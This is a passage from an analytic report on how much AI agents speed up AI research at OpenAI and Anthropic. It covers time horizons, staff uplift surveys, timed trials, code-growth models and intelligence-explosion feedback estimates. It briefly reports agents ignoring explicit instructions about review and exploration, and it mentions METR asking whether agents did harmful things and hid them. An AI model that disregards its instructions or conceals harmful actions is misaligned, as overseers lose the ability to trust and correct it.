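Naam, the critic of METR's chart, read an earlier OpenAI chart of success on research tasks as showing a flat time horizon. OpenAI itself said that success had generally increased across several groups of tasks from January to July.

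The November figures allow a rough check using METR's formula. If every task in the two-to-four-hour group took 2.8 hours and every task in the four-to-eight-hour group took 5.7, the length at which agents succeed half the time would have been about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than the four-month doubling time that Anthropic uses for METR's horizons. Both lengths are estimates, and the March estimate is less reliable because it is much further below the range of the data.

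On this evidence, the horizon grew between March and October, unless a change in the mix of tasks explains the rise. Naam's reading of the earlier chart could still be right, because the horizon could have stayed flat until the summer and then risen quickly when researchers got access to stronger models. Two months of data can't show when the increase took place.

His broader point, that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's estimates, is better supported. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, while OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Some of this gap comes from how the two organisations measure success. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and probably work faster than METR's test-takers, who are new to the code they work on. Real tasks also come with vague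 instructions and no automatic scorer. But an agent has to work under these conditions to speed up research.

### Who leads the work

An agent can complete many tasks while people make all the important decisions. OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produced in 2026 into Epoch AI's categories to see which parts of research its staff delegate. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as has every other category. High-level planning still accounts for a tiny fraction of the tokens.

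Token counts are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. An agent may need a million tokens to build a dataset, but someone can cancel a project in one sentence. If agents made half of all the planning decisions at OpenAI, planning might still account for very few of their tokens.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the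 ideas they named for both models.

These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell how much each participant in a conversation contributed. Still, the change concerns the "decide" and "design" phases, which the counts of code and running time cannot measure.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, which closely matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously, which would be level 5.

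Unlike the share of code, the index takes account of who directs the work. But the result depends on how the company divides up the work and how much weight each part gets. In the data-filter example, the agent takes over the building phase, which used to be 10 of the researcher's 50 working days, and finishes it in 0.2 days. The possible shares are very different:

| Weight given to each part | Share of work that AI leads |
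|---|---|
| Days the researcher used to spend on it | 20% |
| Days she spends on it now | 0.5% |
| Tokens that agents produce | 100%, if she uses agents only for building |

Weighting tasks by the days they used to take shows how much human work AI has replaced. If they are weighted by the days they take now, the index shows what still takes up people's time, but any task that AI does very quickly then counts for almost nothing, so the index could stay low while AI transformed a laboratory's work.

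An index of this kind can also jump after a small improvement. Suppose that in February a quarter of the tasks were just below level 4, because people still had to step in slightly too often for Claude to count as the leader. A modestly better model would bring all of them to level 4 at once, and the index would rise from near zero to 25%, while an average of the levels would rise much less.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. These ratings are subjective, and a model might be too generous about work done by a similar model. If the company uses a newer model as the rater each time, part of the increase may come from the change of rater. Anthropic could test this by having one model rate both the February and August work, and by having people rate a sample without knowing the dates.

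### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an AI-powered research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached this goal. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

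The most obvious objection is that OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition, took the measurements and declared success. The definition is also loose, because it requires that the system "can" carry out such tasks but sets no success rate and no limit on how much help a person may give. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous" intern, but six months later OpenAI's definition specified human direction.

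OpenAI's own data give the claim only limited support. The longest tasks in the success rates OpenAI highlights take four to eight hours, well short of "a few days". If the success rate kept falling with task length at the rate seen in October, agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) without help. That would justify saying the system can do such work, but a researcher couldn't rely on it.

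People also help human interns, and nobody expects an intern to work for three days without asking a question. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. An agent that fails often may still be more useful than an intern if it answers in an hour and can try again immediately. OpenAI published the share of successes that needed intervention, although this made its achievement look smaller.

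Outside evidence is limited to a few experiments, none of which tested the system that OpenAI had in September. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, graders rejected the agents' papers, but the agents faced open-ended questions rather than the well-defined tasks in OpenAI's definition. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. That failure does bear on the claim, because a system that works under human direction has to follow such instructions.

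OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could make it easier to check whether it has met this target by naming the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of human help in advance, and by letting someone else judge the results.

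## Surveys and timed trials of researchers

Usage records show what agents did, but not how much the same researchers would have got done without them. Companies therefore ask their staff to estimate this. A stricter method is a timed trial, in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it, and experimenters compare the times. METR (2026) knew of only one study that had used both methods on the same people and the same measure. Participants in that study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

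### What the questions measure

Most surveys ask for a multiplier, and people's answers depend on whether they think about speed or value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week making a small website with AI. Making it by hand would have taken her 30 times as long, so she would never have started without AI. The table assumes a 40-hour week, no help from AI with the rest of her work, and a website worth as much to her as six hours of that work.

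| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the work you would have done anyway? | 40 / 40 | 1.0x |
| How much more valuable is your week's work? | (36 + 6) / 40 | 1.05x |
| How much longer would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | (36 + 120) / 40 | 3.9x |

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have the last of these questions in mind and therefore overestimate their productivity.

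Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI (half would mean an uplift of 2x). The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had designed the questions about months and fractions to give roughly the same result, but they didn't, so people may be guessing even when the questions are carefully worded.

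Asking researchers whether a model could replace a junior researcher measures the model's ability rather than its effect on their output. A researcher could truthfully say no and still get four times as much done with the model, because it can help a lot without being able to do a junior researcher's whole job. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the model is to that level.

Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep it for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, some people offered more than they earned, and most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

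OpenAI has asked its researchers how much of their team's resources they would give up to keep using AI. The median answers were reportedly 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If 60 people with AI can do the work of 100 without it, each person's uplift is about 1.7x. At an uplift of 4x, a team could lose 75% of its people and still get as much done, and at 12x it could lose 92%. Researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues, though, so their answers could understate what AI is worth to them.

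### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic has published or shared results from several surveys since 2025.

| Date | Who answered | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models of the time | 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median uplift 2x, mean over 3x |
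| February 2026 | 16 employees | Claude Opus 4.6 | Uplift of about 2x |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Median uplift about 4x |
| A few months before October 2026 | Users of the model | Claude Mythos 5 | Uplift of about 6x |
| October 2026 | Users of the model | Strongest internal model | Uplift of about 12x |

HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that staff in the August 2025 survey also said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, mostly tasks that were boring or easy to check.

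The next two surveys, for the system cards of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, were so small that a few people could change the result. If four people in a group of five report 2x and the fifth reports 10x, the fifth answer raises the mean to 3.6x but leaves the median at 2x.

Anthropic also asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and used their answers to help rule out that the model had reached its threshold. In its review of the February risk report, METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of staff could still have said yes, at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including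 its own tests of the model.

The March poll was much larger, and some outsiders doubted its result. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI far sooner. Redwood wants Anthropic to define the quantity precisely and to say what its leaders believe the figure to be. One possible definition is "serial labor acceleration", meaning how much faster the same people would have to work without AI to have the same effect. Redwood would prefer a third party to run the surveys, and suggests that Anthropic could leave them out of its system cards if it doesn't think they are informative.

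Press accounts of the October result differ on whether 12x is an average or a maximum, and on whether it measures productivity or speed. The Indian Express reports that users of the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Mythos 5. Infobae reports "up to" 12 times as fast. An average of 12x shouldn't be compared with a median of 4x without knowing how the answers were spread, since half the users could have said 4x and the other half 20x. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious than his staff. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

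### Trials with a stopwatch

METR ran its first randomised trial in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. If developers had chosen for themselves, they would have tended to use AI on the tasks where they expected it to help, and a comparison of the times would have mixed up the effect of AI with differences between the tasks.

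Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The experts METR consulted were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. METR examined 20 features of the trial that could have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. It concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

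The slowdown was measured with early-2025 models and developers who knew their code unusually well, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect on research today. The developers' misjudgement may be more relevant, but it is hard to know how to correct later surveys for it. They believed that work with AI took 80% of the normal time, when it took 119%. One way to correct for this is to assume that people always overestimate the share of time saved by 39 percentage points. Another is to assume that work with AI always takes about 1.5 times as long as people think.

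| Self-reported uplift | After subtracting 39 points from the time saved | After dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 12x | 2.1x | 8x |

The two methods agree fairly well at 2x but differ widely at 12x. Neither has much evidence to support it, because Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI agents than those 16 developers had and use much better models.

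METR then ran a follow-up but reported in February that it could not trust the results (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who signed up. According to METR's progress report for that winter, some who did join withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut five of them to four hours each and the other five to nine hours each, saving her 35% of her time overall. She doesn't want to risk having to do the first five by hand, so she enters only the other five in the trial. METR would then measure a saving of 10%.

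Developers who ran several agents at once caused a different problem. If a developer works on three tasks at the same time and finishes them all after three hours, each task is recorded as taking three hours. If each would have taken her two hours by hand, the trial would show her as 50% slower with AI, even though she did six hours' work in three.

The raw data still pointed to some speed-up. METR believes the true effect was larger and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more they gained. It has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

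Trials also take more of researchers' time as AI improves, because some participants have to do the tasks without it. If the 12x figure were right, a job that takes an Anthropic researcher one day with AI would take more than two working weeks without it. A company trying to stay ahead of its competitors is unlikely to give up that much of its researchers' time.

### Estimates from outside and from code

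Some researchers have estimated uplift without running a survey or a trial. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026. It estimated that the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen to about 1.6x by the time of the post. That is below the 2x that Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

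Kwa (2026) estimated a higher figure from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's count of merged code. He assumed that code had stayed as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025. He tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and only Claude checked his calculations.

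Estimates of uplift depend heavily on such assumptions. A common formula in economics calculates uplift by raising the growth in code to a power equal to coding's share of the job. If coding is half the job, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8x. If agents use twice as many lines for the same purpose, the real growth in code is fourfold and the uplift is 2x. If coding is only a quarter of the job, the uplift is 1.7x even without the extra lines.

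### Why people misjudge their own uplift

A researcher who reports a 4x gain from AI is comparing a week she remembers with a week without AI that she has to imagine. The comparison gets harder the longer she has worked with AI. Respondents to METR's survey had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months. By October 2026, some of Anthropic's researchers may not have written a program by hand for a year or more.

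Extra tasks that researchers would otherwise have skipped inflate the answers further. If a researcher does everything four times as fast with Claude, she completes work in a 40-hour week that would previously have taken her 160 hours. If 27% of that work is extra, about 117 hours' worth remains, or 2.9x. The extra tasks had some value, so her real uplift is between 2.9x and 4x. The 27% figure is from August 2025, and the share could well be larger now that models can do bigger jobs.

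The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, even though it paid most participants an average of $200 each. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, perhaps because AI helps them more or because people who believe in it use it more. Anthropic picked heavy users for its Opus 4.5 survey, and its October figure covers only people who were using the strongest internal model, presumably because they found it useful.

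Colleagues' expectations also influence people's estimates. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates to more realistic levels, but they may have lowered them too far, or do work that AI helps with less. Expectations at an AI company probably push estimates up, since the staff are judging a product that they and their colleagues make. An informal Slack poll could add to the pressure if everyone can see each other's votes.

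METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of its value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more because what they described didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity more than the value. It had too little information about the other two. These results suggest that claims of such large gains need checking against the person's actual work. They don't disprove a 12x gain with a much stronger model in October, because these people were using the models of early 2026.

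### Better surveys

METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, to survey enough people, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity. Managers see the results of several people's work and already have to decide whether AI is worth its cost. They also can't observe how the same team would do without AI, but they have less reason to count every small tool someone built in an afternoon.

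METR also suggests a way to make people think harder about the trade-off question. A company could ask people how much money they would accept to lose AI for a month, then actually take it away from some of them. The company could also see what happened to their work during that month, which would amount to a small trial.

Surveys are more useful for tracking changes in uplift than for measuring its level. If staff overstate their uplift by the same factor each time, the error cancels out when a company compares two dates. A rise from 6x to 12x would mean uplift had doubled, even if the true figures were 2x and 4x. This works only if the question and the kind of people answering stay the same, and if the error doesn't grow. The error might grow because a better model makes it tempting to do more tasks of little value.

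On the same question, METR's respondents estimated an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. They gave all three answers at one sitting, so the series shows how they saw the trend, not how their answers changed over time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their prediction with what they report in 2027. It would also like to repeat the survey inside the major AI companies.

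Talking to staff can provide information that a multiplier can't. For its November assessment, METR had access to Anthropic's internal surveys of uplift by team and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR describes the reported gains as dramatic but "challenging to interpret", and as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. A personal gain of 12x need not speed up the company by the same factor. The staff also told METR that the gain came mostly from AI assisting people and seldom from AI working alone. In its own survey, METR asked how people review their agents' work and whether an agent had ever done something harmful and tried to hide it.

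## From faster tasks to faster research

Surveys and counts of code describe the work that people and agents do. Estimating how much faster a laboratory's models improve as a result requires assumptions about how that work combines with everything else research needs. Depending on those assumptions, the same speed-up in coding can imply a small or a large speed-up in research.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

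speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If half the work goes 8 times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, so it is 1.78 times faster overall. Even if that half took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. The same formula, with p = 0.2 and s = 50, gives the 1.24x uplift for the researcher with the data filter.

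| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 8 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.3x | 5x |
| 95% | 5.9x | 20x |

By this law, the 12x uplift in Anthropic's October poll would require AI to speed up at least 92% of the respondents' work.

The slow part can change over time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called its code review bottleneck a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Once Claude also does some of the reviewing, p rises, and so does the limit on the overall speedup.

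### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, but researchers can often change the mix. When code takes less time to write, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of spending a day thinking about which one to test. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The three standard cases below use p and s as before, and assume that people divide their time to produce the most research.

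- **Strict complements (σ = 0).** Research needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, as people need left and right shoes. The speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), which is Amdahl's law.
- **Constant elasticity.** One kind of work can partly replace the other, always with the same ease. The speed-up is ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)). When σ is exactly 1, this formula becomes s^p, known as the Cobb-Douglas case.
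- **Easy substitutes.** Above σ = 1, people move towards the work that has become faster. In the extreme case either kind of work will do, so everyone does only the faster kind and the speed-up is s.

The next table applies these formulas to a researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now codes 8 times as fast.

| σ | Speed-up of the whole | Time she now spends coding | Growth in her code |
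|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 11% | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 26% | 4.2x |
| 1 | 2.8x | 50% | 8x |
| 2 | 4.5x | 89% | 14x |
| Infinite | 8x | 100% | 16x |

The same tool makes her 1.8 to 8 times as productive. The last column may offer a way to narrow this range, because companies do count their code.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Kwa used this idea in July 2026 to estimate uplift at Anthropic, starting from the eightfold growth in merged code per person. For each value of σ, he calculated the coding speed that would produce this growth, and then the uplift. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

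| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, people must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much of it in less time, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good replacement, they are spending most of their time on it, so a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much.

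The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8. If code had grown 20-fold, the same formulas would give 3.4x at σ = 0.5 and 6.0x at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less precise as Anthropic's code output grows.

Coding and other research work can't be strict complements here, because the amount of code could then at most double. Even if coding took no time, researchers could do only twice as much other work, which would need only twice as much code. Kwa also thinks that Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

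These estimates treat a line of code today as equal to a line from before 2025. Kwa relaxed this assumption by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming AI helps much less with high-stakes work. In one version, AI speeds up low-stakes code by a factor of 13.8 and high-stakes code by only 2.4, which gives an uplift of 2.39x. His plausible range for this model was 2.33x to 2.66x.

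The estimate could fall further if AI writes wordier code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold growth by 1.8 lowers Kwa's range to 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and the models used during the later rise to 8 times did not seem much wordier.

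Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5-fold, and the uplift is about 1.6x. One reader commenting on the analysis pointed out that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which may be good for business but does little for research. Another, who writes code with agents, said their team was now short of good product ideas, since it could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

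The reader who made the point about products also questioned Kwa's logic. Kwa assumes that researchers spend their time well, and infers from the eightfold growth that code can replace a good deal of other work. Someone confident that it can't could infer from the same figure that researchers are spending their time badly, and the growth in code doesn't show which of them is right.

Researchers could have a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, without changing what the code does, and compare how much is left. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents give an uplift of about 2.5x. AI also helps with other work, and a 1.3x speed-up there would raise his basic estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x.

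### Adding compute

Even a very productive researcher needs machines for experiments. A simple way to include them is to treat progress as

labour^a × compute^(1−a)

where a is the weight of labour. As an illustration, suppose that a is 0.3, that AI makes a laboratory's researchers 12 times as effective, and that computing power (compute) grows no faster than before. Progress then speeds up by 12^0.3, or about 2.1x. This is close to METR's estimate of about 2x for Anthropic in October, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because the 12x comes from an informal poll and nobody has measured a.

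Cotra's rough guess that a laboratory needs a 10x uplift to double its pace also corresponds to a weight of 0.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested 0.55, according to Kwa.

| Effective labour | Progress if a = 0.3 | Progress if a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 2.1x |
| 12x | 2.1x | 3.9x |

With Greenblatt's weight, a laboratory needs only a 3.5x uplift to double its pace. Kwa's basic estimate of 2.83x would give a speed-up of about 1.8x, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up its progress by well under 2x.

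Kwa also worries that a threshold based only on AI's contribution could miss a larger change. If uplift reached 3.5x while compute grew eightfold in two years, AI would have only just doubled the pace of progress by Greenblatt's formula, but labour and compute together would provide 5.1 times as much research effort. Progress would speed up by less than that because ideas get harder to find, but society would still have less time to prepare.

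### How far do experiments limit research?

The formula with fixed weights assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 1. If σ is lower, extra labour soon stops helping. If it is higher, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. The paper estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with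 about 2.6% more compute per employee.

A company may need large experiments to learn about its largest model, so they then changed one assumption and counted how many experiments of nearly that size a company could afford. Models were growing so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

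The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between their figures is very large.

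Other researchers have relied on judgement. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. By the formula above, this 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress 7.7x if a is 0.3 and 42x if a is 0.55. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute alone, the opposite extreme from forecasts based on labour. They called this plausible but chose it mainly because it simplified their forecast.

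On the other side, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that most people would expect an AI company to do far worse if its staff became much slower and less able, even if it kept all its machines. The post argues that the company should therefore do far better with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each running 50 times as fast, and its best guess is a 20-fold speed-up. The comparison shows that labour matters at today's level, but the value of adding more could still fall off sharply.

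How much faster tasks speed up research depends heavily on whether AI gets good at choosing experiments. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that excellent choices could partly make up for slow experiments, but argues that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations chose experiments badly, so they would have wasted scarce compute.

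Agents also use compute that could otherwise go to experiments. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless that share started out tiny, it is now noticeable.

A laboratory could find out more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff, extra compute or both, and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

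### When each gain speeds up the next

The calculations so far treat AI's help as fixed. But faster research produces better models, which may speed up research further. At the same time, researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

Suppose a laboratory's algorithms have an efficiency of 100 and its researchers add 30 points a year, which is 30% growth. Some years later, efficiency is 200. The laboratory has the same staff and machines, but better models to help them. If the researchers now add 60 points a year, growth is still 30%. If they add 80, growth has risen to 40% and progress is accelerating. If they add only 45, growth has fallen to 22.5% and will probably keep falling.

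Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, call the middle outcome here, with 80 points, self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%. A laboratory could double its pace with AI and still fall short of this if the help from each new model grew too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. Full automation doesn't guarantee it either, because in the economists' models, diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted.

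Compute can be such a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu show that when experiments and labour are strict complements, a fixed stock of machines would allow explosive growth only if ideas became easier to find over time. Human researchers could then have caused the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

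return to research × effect of better models on research effort × effect of better algorithms on models > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI use. They estimate that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. They use 6.5 for the third number, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

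They had almost no evidence for how much uplift grows with each point a model gains, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when any uplift was small or doubtful. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview is right, uplift grows by about 9% per point (1.09^16 is roughly 4). On this estimate, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

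| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | Estimated from published models, with little reliable data since 2024 |
| Growth in research effort | 3x a year | Estimated growth in staff and chips; no data on how much compute research agents use |
| Effect of algorithms on ECI | 6.5 | Measured from the link between training compute and scores, assuming better algorithms have the same effect as more compute |
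| Effect of ECI on research effort | 9% per point | Guessed from one staff survey |

Changing these inputs can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, including 2.5x a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10x a year for all stages of training. Using 2.5x raises the threshold from 15% to about 18%. Using 10x lowers it to about 7%, which would make the 9% estimate high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

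The 9% average is probably too high because it treats staff uplift as total research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold uplift over 16 points increases research effort by only about 5% per point, and with a weight of 0.3 by less than 3%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Staff reported twice as much uplift from Anthropic's strongest model in October as from Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling would be above the threshold if the two models were less than about 5 ECI points apart, or less than 1.5 points apart with a labour weight of 0.3.

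Two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broader ones.

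In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring AI's contribution with a single quantity. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the research down. It must also do more work per unit of compute, or a fixed number of chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

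For an acceleration to sustain itself, the return on each kind of improvement must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of total past research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the required doubling in efficiency. He drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

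The higher of his two estimates rests on strong assumptions. He assumes a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, although METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so his results don't show whether a compute shortage would stop the acceleration.

Efficiency is still the more uncertain part of the calculation. Tadepalli found that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Companies could help narrow the range by publishing how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024.

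## Measuring acceleration from the models' own scores

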